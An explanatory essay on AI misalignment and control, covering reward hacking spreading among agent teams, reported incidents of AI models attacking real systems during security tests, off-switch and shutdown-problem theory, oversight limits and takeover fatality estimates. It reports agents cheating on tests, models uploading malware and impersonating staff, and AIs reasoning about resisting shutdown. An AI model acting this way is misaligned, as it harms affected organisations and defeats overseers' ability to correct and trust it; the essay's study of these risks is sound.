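Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, so it matters whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

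Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, a third of the agents who saw them still cheated.

Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. Changing only the label from "rejected" to "accepted" made copying much more common. Vaid also suggests that a teammate's cheat shows an agent how to cheat, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats. Neither explanation requires the model to have a hidden goal. Its weights and instructions were the same in both conditions, and only its surroundings differed.

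The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of agents who hadn't. The difference almost vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no labels. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Warnings from honest agents also cut the share who cheated from 30% to 12% after three further rounds.

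The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and never copied one. Anthropic's training may explain this, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival did.

Google DeepMind saw something similar when 100 of its agents worked together on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a flaw in the grading, and false proofs then spread through a shared library to agents looking for good technique. But tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, checking the fakes, warning the others and filing complaints. They outnumbered the cheaters but failed because nobody had given them a way to enforce the rules.

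This behaviour is little evidence of malice, because the agents in Vaid's experiments faced a test that honest work couldn't pass, and nobody got hurt if they cheated. The stakes were higher in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behaviour spread among those agents too, though perhaps mostly to ones that were already looking for ways to cheat.

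### Reckless behaviour on real systems

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of its models doing real damage. In four incidents, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents in July, and the company regarded them at the time as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that everything around it was simulated, and Anthropic accepted that Claude believed this.

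Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. In September, after a closer look, Anthropic changed its mind and called this behaviour misaligned. The researchers reran the model from points midway through the incident, changing the evidence about whether its surroundings were real. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same messages out of context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic describes this as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

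Another Claude model worked out that its target was real and broke off the attack, but it usually didn't when the researchers reran the test. A third, Claude Opus 4.7, knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the exercise allowed this. It became much less willing to proceed once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to hide what it had done or wanted anything beyond finishing the exercise. It also searched about 481 million other transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The rate is tiny, but in most of those runs the model had no opportunity to break into anything. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is a clear improvement but still a high rate. The company's checks before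 release had given no warning of this behavior, and it never found a single cause in the training.

Other developers have had similar trouble. According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), about 40 Gemini 4 Argon agents that had been given an impossible task and told never to give up tried to get into the systems of Epoch AI, a real research organisation. Some posed as its employees to ask for information. The agents also set up a kind of message board to share ways around the restrictions. Epoch AI noticed the unusual activity and responded while it was still going on, which is reassuring, but agents kept finding new routes to its website after the researchers running the test had blocked the old ones.

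In more ordinary conditions, misbehaviour is much rarer. *Gram* (2026) put Gemini models into 17 simulated workplaces that gave them a reason to sabotage something. They misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and many of those cases came from overeagerness to reach a goal or play a role. Even so, a model with a 2% chance of misbehaving in each such situation has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred of them, which is tolerable as long as people can repair the damage.

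### AI that repairs AI

Developers have found ways to reduce many of these faults, and AI can now do much of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known failures to fix in small open models, among them deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again. The researchers hid one test for each failure from the agents.

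The best methods reduced all ten failures, did well on the hidden tests, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with experience in alignment research each got up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the humans' best idea on all seven failures the humans worked on. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

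The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't see their scores and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to look good by luck. All ten repaired models also got somewhat worse at following precise instructions, although never by enough to fail the researchers' rather lenient check. The agents cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance.

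In an early follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% from Anthropic's full training. If a weaker AI can align a stronger one, people might not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could align a system they understand and let it align its successor, repeating the process with each more capable system.

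In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents study the central difficulty in this plan, which is how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can judge its answers. Anthropic reports that, for about $18,000, the agents found a method that recovered 97% of the performance otherwise lost to poor supervision. However, the researchers could score each method against known right answers, and with a superintelligence there might be none.

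The main worry in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is that automated research could persuade people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them. The AIs could make honest mistakes on questions where people can't check the answers. Small failures also compound over a chain of successors. If each generation had a 97% chance of passing on its good values, and nobody could correct a failure, the values would have only about a 74% chance of surviving ten handovers. But a generation that was better at alignment than the last might make the next handover safer.

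### Systems their makers cannot evaluate

Everything above concerns models whose work people can still check with some effort, for example by running the code or looking up the right answer. A superintelligence might propose a new design for the power grid that no engineer could fully follow, and its graders would have to reward it for looking right. The effects of this kind of reward found in current models should therefore carry over, and would probably be worse, because training reinforces whatever graders fail to notice and they would miss more in work they can't fully understand. But there is no reason to expect the same rates, such as the 2% of tempting situations in which Gemini misbehaved.

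The successful repairs carry over less easily. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents need a measurable failure to work on, and that some failures may first appear in more capable models or only after days of independent work. Such failures would be slow to study, so alignment could keep improving and still fall behind capabilities.

Optimists can point out that these failures look nothing like the alien wants that Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce. The models' faults are mostly exaggerated versions of what developers rewarded, such as finishing the task and getting a high score. Anthropic's models attacked real companies because they were trying too hard to do as they were told. The faults respond to training, sometimes to a single sentence of it, and newer Claude models reason less self-servingly than older ones. Good behaviour, like bad, seems to generalise, since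 the repaired models also did better in situations nobody had trained them for.

Pessimists can answer that developers found nearly all of these faults after the fact. Anthropic's tests missed Mythos 5's recklessness, and a model learned from Google's penalty to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Models also seem to notice increasingly often when they are being tested, which makes each clean result weaker evidence of safety. No present system could take over the world, so it is not surprising that none has tried. Tarsney's work suggests that the same goals could lead to different behaviour once a takeover was likely to succeed.

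Both readings fit the data, because they disagree about a situation that hasn't happened yet. But if training almost always produced goals unrelated to what developers wanted, it would be odd for the models to have so many recognisable virtues, and for their vices to be so easy to trace. This makes it hard to justify a 98% chance that a superintelligence would turn on people. Developers still get unpleasant surprises from systems they can check, so anyone who puts the chance below 1% has to explain why developers should succeed with systems they can't check.

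The incidents also suggest a danger that doesn't depend on strange goals. Mythos 5 had a modest goal and showed no sign of trying to hurt anyone, but it kept going despite good evidence that the people affected were real. A superintelligence with the same fault and control of a country's industry could kill enormous numbers of people during an ordinary assignment, though killing everyone would probably take something more persistent than carelessness.

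## Whether people could stop a superintelligence with the wrong goals

If training gives a superintelligence goals that conflict with human survival, control is the only safeguard left. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that the "unstopped" factor, the chance that control then fails, is close to 1, not just that control is difficult.

An AI with almost any task has some reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it's dead. This complicates the approach Turing imagined in a 1951 radio talk, in which people keep thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

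### An AI that leaves its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure whether a particular action would be good for them. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

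Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the human. Acting at once yields −5 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits and the human knows which case it is, the human will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −20, so waiting yields +5 on average. The robot therefore does best to leave the switch working, even if nobody orders it to, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

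With a human who always decides correctly, the advantage of waiting over the better of the two alternatives is

$$\Delta = \min\{P(\text{good}) \times \text{average gain},\; P(\text{bad}) \times \text{average loss}\}.$$

In the example, this is the smaller of 5 and 10. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

If the robot is certain that the action is good, $P(\text{bad})$ is zero and waiting has no advantage, since acting and waiting both yield +10. If the human would also wrongly switch the robot off one time in ten, waiting yields only +9, and the robot does better to disable the switch. A robot that was certain but wrong would reason the same way.

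Human error can remove the robot's incentive to wait even when the robot is unsure. In the original example, suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth $5 - 15e$, which is negative once the human is wrong more than a third of the time. The failure is harmless in this case because the robot expects the action to do damage and would switch itself off instead.

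The failure is more dangerous when the AI expects its action to be good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and +90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. The gain from asking is so small that Rob would do better not to ask if it misheard more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers.

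A superintelligence might often be in Rob's position, confident in its plan and dealing with people who make more mistakes than it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should obviously not offer the toddler an off switch. A superintelligence might likewise conclude that adults should not be able to switch it off.

Designers could make an AI less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. Neth adds that an AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to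 ask, in case the answer misleads it.

The main limitation is that the game assumes the robot already wants what is best for the human. It shows how an AI with good intentions but incomplete knowledge could accept correction, which would be very valuable if its training had gone slightly wrong. But an AI that only wants to calculate more digits of pi doesn't care what is best for the human, so it would treat someone reaching for the switch only as a sign that they are about to interrupt its work.

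### The shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley doesn't assume that the AI wants what people want, and proves three theorems about why such an AI is hard to design.

According to the first, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. This depends on six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no aversion to tampering with the button in itself. An engineer who wants an AI to leave the button alone has to design it so that it fails to meet at least one of these conditions or doesn't care whether anyone presses the button.

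The second theorem suggests that a useful AI will usually care whether the button is pressed. Suppose an AI's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. For any given length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the AI can rank every pair of outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. For example, if it were indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it would have to prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. In the other 30 or more pairs, it would have a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

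To be useful, an AI must be patient enough to sometimes accept a loss now for a bigger gain later. Thornley's third theorem shows that such an AI will in some cases also accept a loss now to influence the button later, and that a more patient AI will accept a larger loss. So we can't count on the effort of tampering to deter it.

Thornley treats the conditions as things engineers might change. One idea is to train the AI to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was strong and general enough. Another is to break the assumption that the AI can rank every pair of outcomes. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have preferences only between games of the same length. In a small grid game, their agents collected coins efficiently but didn't favour longer games over shorter ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out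 the drawback that such an agent chooses at random between a short game with few coins and a long one with many, no matter how many more coins the long game offers.

Thorstad also denies that Thornley's theorems show a catastrophe to be likely. The theorems describe what an AI wants before anyone has asked it to stop. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something is going badly wrong, and an AI that cared about people would take that into account. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Showing that an AI will sometimes disobey is very different from showing that it would ignore an emphatic warning and carry on until it had caused a catastrophe.

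This is a good objection to anyone who infers catastrophe from the theorems alone. It also gives some hope if an AI's values are flawed but not alien, because such an AI might still stop if people pleaded with it. But the objection assumes the AI cares about people. An AI that doesn't would treat a shutdown request as useful evidence that people have noticed what it is doing.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's unusual proposal to build an AI whose main goal is to be switched off. While it was too weak to reach the switch, it would pursue a secondary goal of doing the work people gave it. Once it was strong enough to escape their control, it would shut itself down. But a company might not want a product that does this just as it becomes most capable. An AI that badly wanted people to switch it off might also threaten them until they did, which is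 the other half of Thornley's first theorem.

People must also be able to use the switch without causing serious harm. *The Law of Stop* quotes the condition that the surrounding infrastructure can cope when a machine stops. If a superintelligence ran the hospitals and the power grid, switching it off might kill thousands of people, and its operators might wait too long because they weren't sure anything was wrong.

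### What the halting problem rules out

Could people check that a superintelligence is harmless before they run it? Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that this is impossible in principle. They build on Turing's proof that no program can examine every other program and always tell whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is known as the halting problem. Their argument goes as follows:

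1. Suppose there were a perfect checker that could tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program whose behaviour is in question. Write a new program that first runs it in isolation and then, if it ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if the original one stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect checker.

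To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with input as complex as the state of the world. Checking it would then mean checking every possible program.

The proof is correct, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that engineers need to check particular programs, not all possible ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is clearly harmless. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Engineers have verified that an operating system works as specified. They could also try to build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since most of those would be useless to it.

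The proof also does not rule out a checker that approves a program only if it can prove that the program is safe. Such a checker would never approve a harmful program, though it would reject many harmless ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence restricted in this way couldn't help with epidemics or poverty. This is a serious practical objection, and CSER concedes that complex AI may be very hard to predict in practice. The length of the proof may not be the main difficulty, since computers could check even an enormous one. Somebody would still have to define harm precisely enough for a computer to check, and describe the world accurately enough for the result to be true outside the computer.

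The theorem therefore gives us no reason to put the "unstopped" factor close to 1. It applies equally to the software people use every day, most of which has never hurt anyone. It does rule out a single test that would certify every future AI.

### Three obstacles to lasting oversight

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that oversight could protect people for thousands of years.

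One reason people might fail to stop a superintelligence is that every safeguard depends on something fallible. If a person has to approve an AI's use of weapons, that person might not realize what the AI is trying to do. A shutdown switch might fail, and the people who write monitoring software make mistakes. The Argument adds that people might not follow even a perfect plan for confining a superintelligence. They already copy large amounts of AI output onto their own computers and run it without supervision.

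The safeguards would also have to be almost perfect, because small yearly risks add up over a long period, and a safeguard that works on one generation of AI may not work on the next.

The remaining obstacle, according to Cappelen and colleagues, is that safeguards won't improve in step with the dangers, even if AI helps improve them. Safety may be ahead most of the time, but each new AI ability may still create a period when nobody yet knows how to control it. Suppose that 95% of years are safe, with a 0.001% chance of disaster in each, and the other 5% are dangerous, with a 1% chance in each. About 98% of the risk would then come from the dangerous years, so making the safe years even safer would hardly reduce the total.

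Cappelen and colleagues also argue that success would not last, because developers who have a safe system will try to build a more powerful one. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI that could destroy a small city. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody restricts further development, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

These are good reasons not to rely on oversight forever, but weaker reasons to expect it to fail soon, because oversight might need to last only until researchers could build AIs that deserved to be trusted. If that took 20 years, the safeguards wouldn't need to be nearly as reliable as if they had to last 3,000. But if AI research sped up enormously, the dangerous periods that Cappelen and colleagues expect to be spread over centuries could all fall within those 20 years.

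### Whether people get only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares think that control has to work the first time. Developers can test their methods safely only on AIs that are too weak to take over, but at some point they will have to rely on those methods with an AI that is strong enough. Engineers usually improve their designs by studying failures. A failure with the stronger AI would be the most informative one, but it would kill the engineers before they could fix their methods and try again.

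The earlier tests can still be useful, but how useful depends on how much the first dangerous AI differs from the last safe one. Three replies are meant to make that difference smaller or less important.

One reply is that progress will be gradual. The Argument's reviewer thinks the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight. If each AI is only slightly better than the last, methods that worked on one have a good chance of working on the next.

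But a small change in ability can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose an AI would try to take over only if it had at least a 50% chance of success. It would behave perfectly if its chance were 45%, but a slightly more capable successor with a 55% chance would attack. Gradual progress helps more if some AIs are reckless or overestimate their chances. An AI that tried with a 5% chance would fail 19 times out of 20, and its failure would warn everyone. People would still have to learn the right lesson, and Cappelen and colleagues expect them to be tempted to blame human error or fix one feature and carry on. Gradual progress therefore makes it less likely that people would have only one, unprepared attempt at stopping a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that they would be ready.

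Another reply is that earlier AIs can oversee later ones. This works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. A simple proof-checker can confirm a proof that no human could have found, even if the AI that wrote it is untrustworthy. Oversight works less well for a plan to reform the economy, because a weaker AI might not be able to tell a brilliant plan from a disastrous one.

The overseer might also share the faults of the AI it is watching, especially if the same company trained both. Suppose an overseer normally misses 1% of dangerous acts, but there is a 5% chance that it shares the other AI's fault and misses all of them. It would then miss about 6% on average. Adding a second overseer that shares the fault whenever the first does would reduce this only to about 5%, even if their ordinary mistakes were independent. Overseers that work in different ways would help more.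 They would also need some power to act, since Google DeepMind's whistleblowing agents outnumbered the cheats and still couldn't stop them.

Even with these problems, AI oversight is a good reason not to treat control as hopeless. People trying to control a new superintelligence would have help from AIs almost as capable as it is. Oversight would help much less if the new AI were far more capable than every AI that people had reason to trust.

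The last reply is that rival AIs might keep one another in check. If several superintelligences wanted different things, each would have a reason to stop any other from taking over the world. Cappelen and colleagues think such a stalemate could let humanity survive, but they expect its effectiveness to fluctuate, like that of other kinds of oversight. One AI might make a discovery that put it ahead of the others, and it would need to stay ahead only long enough to take over.

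The rivals might also make a deal. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight over the world's resources, but the war would destroy half of those resources. Each AI would have a 50% chance of winning the rest, so it could expect 25% of the original total. If they divided the resources peacefully, each would get 50%. Both would therefore prefer a deal, as long as they could trust each other to keep it. But the deal need not include a share for people, and a war could kill people even if neither AI was trying to.

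People would be much safer if at least one of the rival AIs cared about them and was strong enough to secure their survival. That would require someone to have succeeded in aligning an AI before one with the wrong goals got too far ahead.

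## Whether an AI that had taken power would let people live

A successful takeover would leave people unable to protect themselves, but it wouldn't necessarily kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone would die. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover would have about a one in four chance of causing extinction. Both sides agree that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a reason.

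Greenblatt describes three ways people could die:

- **As a means to power.** An AI that wasn't sure of winning might start a pandemic to weaken the opposition, or kill people afterwards so that they couldn't take power back. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many people.
- **As a side effect of industrial growth.** Machines might build so many factories and power plants that the oceans boiled, or take the Earth apart for its materials.
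- **Because the AI wanted it.** People appear throughout the training data, so an AI might end up with preferences about them in particular. It might want them dead, or want to alter them so much that Greenblatt counts the result as death.

A weaker AI would be more likely to kill for power, because people would be a greater threat to it. But killing people could make it lose human allies it still needed.

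### If the AI did not care at all

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Soares argues that such an AI could use Earth's resources as well as mining asteroids, though many readers expect it to leave Earth alone. Plants and animals contain energy, and the AI would gain by burning them if that released more energy than it used to collect them. It would also want the Sun's energy, and if it surrounded the Sun with collectors, Earth would freeze.

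Another reason for an indifferent AI to kill people is that they might build a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks killing people would be easier for it than watching them forever.

The survival of cows and horses alongside people doesn't reassure Soares that an AI would let humans live. Farmers keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same materials into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around. An AI that could turn the atoms in humans into better workers would keep humans only if it liked having them around.

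Some of these gains would be small. Soares roughly estimates that burning all the living things on a square metre of land would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. In a reply to Soares, Carl Shulman pointed out that an AI society could provide several superintelligent guards for every human, since running them would take few more resources than keeping the human alive. But a completely indifferent AI would take even a tiny gain, because it would see nothing wrong with killing people to get it. Soares's argument is therefore strong if the AI is completely indifferent.

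### What it would cost to spare people

The main reply to Soares is that sparing people would be extraordinarily cheap, so that even a very slight motive could be enough. Greenblatt argues roughly as follows:

1. An AI with all the power could eventually spread to other galaxies, and its resources on Earth would be a speck compared with what it would have later.
2. Sparing people would mostly cost it time. It would have to hold back some of its early growth, or pause while it moved people into shelters. Greenblatt expects this to take less than a month, and very likely less than a year.
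3. A delay has a price, because distant galaxies slip out of reach as the universe expands. But this happens over billions of years, and a month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years. Greenblatt thinks the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually have.
4. If the AI were willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people, it could therefore pay this price a thousand times over.

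Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), estimates that an AI would lose a similarly tiny share of the Sun's output, about one part in two billion, by leaving a gap in its solar collectors to keep Earth lit. But he argues that the small size of the loss is not a reason for the AI to accept it. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

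This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people would be safe just because space is big. It doesn't refute Greenblatt, who agrees that the AI would need some motive to spare people. Paul Christiano, who also replied to Soares, argued that sparing people would take such a tiny share of the AI's resources that almost any preference about them would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks people would spend far more than that on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well.

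The AI's concern for people would also have to grow with its wealth. If sparing them meant giving up a billionth of the reachable universe, the AI might lose a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI that valued humanity's survival only as much as owning a million stars would let people die to get the galaxy. An AI that set aside a fixed share of its wealth for people, however small, might save them. Humans often care about others in proportion to what they have. Few of us would wipe out a peaceful planet to make our own civilisation a billionth richer.

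### Traces of care

An AI might care a little about people because it learned from human writing, which is full of concern for others, and because developers rewarded it for kindness. Christiano argued that minds tend to acquire their preferences messily, and said he knew of no intelligent system that would reliably care nothing about the civilisation that made it.

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that acts kindly 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind, and that a small preference for conserving humans would have to coexist with all its other preferences. Many people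 want to conserve nature, but given the power, they might remove the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to conserve humans might similarly change them to suit its other preferences.

They also list ways in which an AI could want "free people getting what they want" and still produce something terrible. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might decide that every animal is a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, which outnumber all other animals.

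But these examples are stronger evidence that the future would be bad than that people would die out. A population stuck with the values of the 2020s for ten thousand years would still be alive. Yudkowsky and Soares can show that everyone would die only if something other than living people would best satisfy most of the slight preferences an AI might have about people. They expect this, much as they expect an AI that likes approving looks to find a better source of them than people. If training gives AIs something like ordinary decency towards whoever already exists, keeping those people alive is the obvious way to satisfy it. The behaviour of present models fits this second possibility better, but nobody has seen whether such decency would last in a system that can remake the world.

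### Trade with others who care

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive, or at least keep records of them, in case it one day met aliens who would trade for them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

A stranger version needs no aliens. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes this:

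1. Suppose that people succeed in aligning a superintelligence, and that their descendants spread through space.
2. The descendants run many simulations of worlds like ours at the moment when an AI takes over. They make these so realistic that a young AI can't tell them from reality.
3. If a simulated AI spares people, and rewrites itself so that it can never harm them, the descendants give it ten real planets. If it harms people, the best it can hope for is a computer to run on.
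4. An AI that takes over the real world can't rule out that it is in one of the simulations, so it has a reason to spare people.

If $p$ is the AI's probability that it is being tested, sparing Earth gains it ten planets with probability $p$ and costs it one planet with probability $1-p$. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare people whenever

$$10p > 1-p,$$

which means whenever $p$ is above about 9%. This is a form of acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do.

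According to Matolcsi, Soares objects that humanity's chance of success might be tiny. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, the successful descendants would be too rare to buy the rest of us even one star. Matolcsi replies that the odds look much better if we count from 200 years ago instead of from today. Soares also doubts that the descendants would choose to spend their planets this way. Matolcsi plans to spend some of his own, and thinks a few people like him would be enough.

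The arithmetic is sound, but the AI would have to take the offer seriously, and nobody can test whether it would. The offer also depends on promises made on behalf of descendants who may not exist or may not keep them. Matolcsi concedes that even if the offer works, the takeover itself could be deadly. Relying on this argument would be reckless, but it does make it harder to be 99% sure that an AI would have no reason to spare people.

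### When a slight motive would fail

Greenblatt gives three situations in which a slight motive would not be enough.

The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it wanted by nearly 1%, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also gain less from a takeover that took years, and would be more willing to make deals with people beforehand.

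An AI that owned everything would lose little from a delay of a few days, but if several AIs were racing one another, one that moved a few days faster might end up with most of the resources. Each AI might then kill people in its haste, even if all of them would have preferred not to. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Rivalry between AIs might help people prevent a takeover, but it could also make a takeover deadlier. Soares expects any such struggle to be short, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

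An AI that wanted to spare people might still never get round to it, just as most people and large organisations never do some small, easy thing they would like to do. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is possible but unlikely, because people would be physically in the way of the enormous industrial project the AI was planning, so it would have to consider them.

### Putting the estimate together

Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive fails at about 20%. That leaves a chance of roughly 70% that the motive exists and works. He then makes the figures a little more favourable, because the AI might care much more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with these guesses, all of which assume that a takeover has happened:

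| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or altered | 8% | 4% |
| Winning or keeping power | No separate figure; on average a quarter of people die | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 22% if the causes are independent, and Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore

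$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51,$$

or about half. This is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity would probably die.

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and none of his numbers comes from data. The most important is his 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people, whether from training or trade. One reader who liked the framework couldn't put that chance above 10–15%. Since Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no such motive would kill everyone, using the reader's figure would raise the chance of extinction from about 25% to more than 85%. Most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about this premise, and there is very little evidence about it.

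Greenblatt and Soares differ partly over what counts as death. Greenblatt doesn't count it as death if an AI copies someone's mind into a computer with their consent. Soares wrote that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity having a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, and that he counts many of the stranger outcomes as death. If survival means that living humans persist, then life in a zoo would qualify, but existing only as a computer copy would not.

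One critic of Greenblatt's estimate expects a much more polarised outcome, in which either relatively few people die or nearly everyone does. This critic sees only an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people, and expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. The critic argues that people would fight back as the oceans heated up, which would give the AI a reason to kill the rest of them. Defences also tend to fail all at once, as when an army collapses and leaves civilians exposed. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, where usually nobody dies and few of the fatal accidents kill around half the passengers.

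The argument about fighting back is persuasive if people notice the takeover while they can still resist. It applies less once the takeover is complete, because an AI with nothing to fear from people gains little by killing them. The comparison with airliners is weak, because passengers all hit the ground together, whereas people live all over the world and a disaster can easily kill only half of them. Still, the critic is right that an AI willing to kill billions would often have little reason to spare the rest.

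### Making a deal before it is too late

People could also try to make peace more attractive than conquest. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), uses a standard model of why countries fight. The reasoning is the same as for two rival AIs that divide resources instead of fighting over them. If the AI would win with probability $p$, and the war would cost it a share $c$ of the resources, it should accept any deal that gives it more than $p - c$. People could then keep up to

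$$1 - p + c.$$

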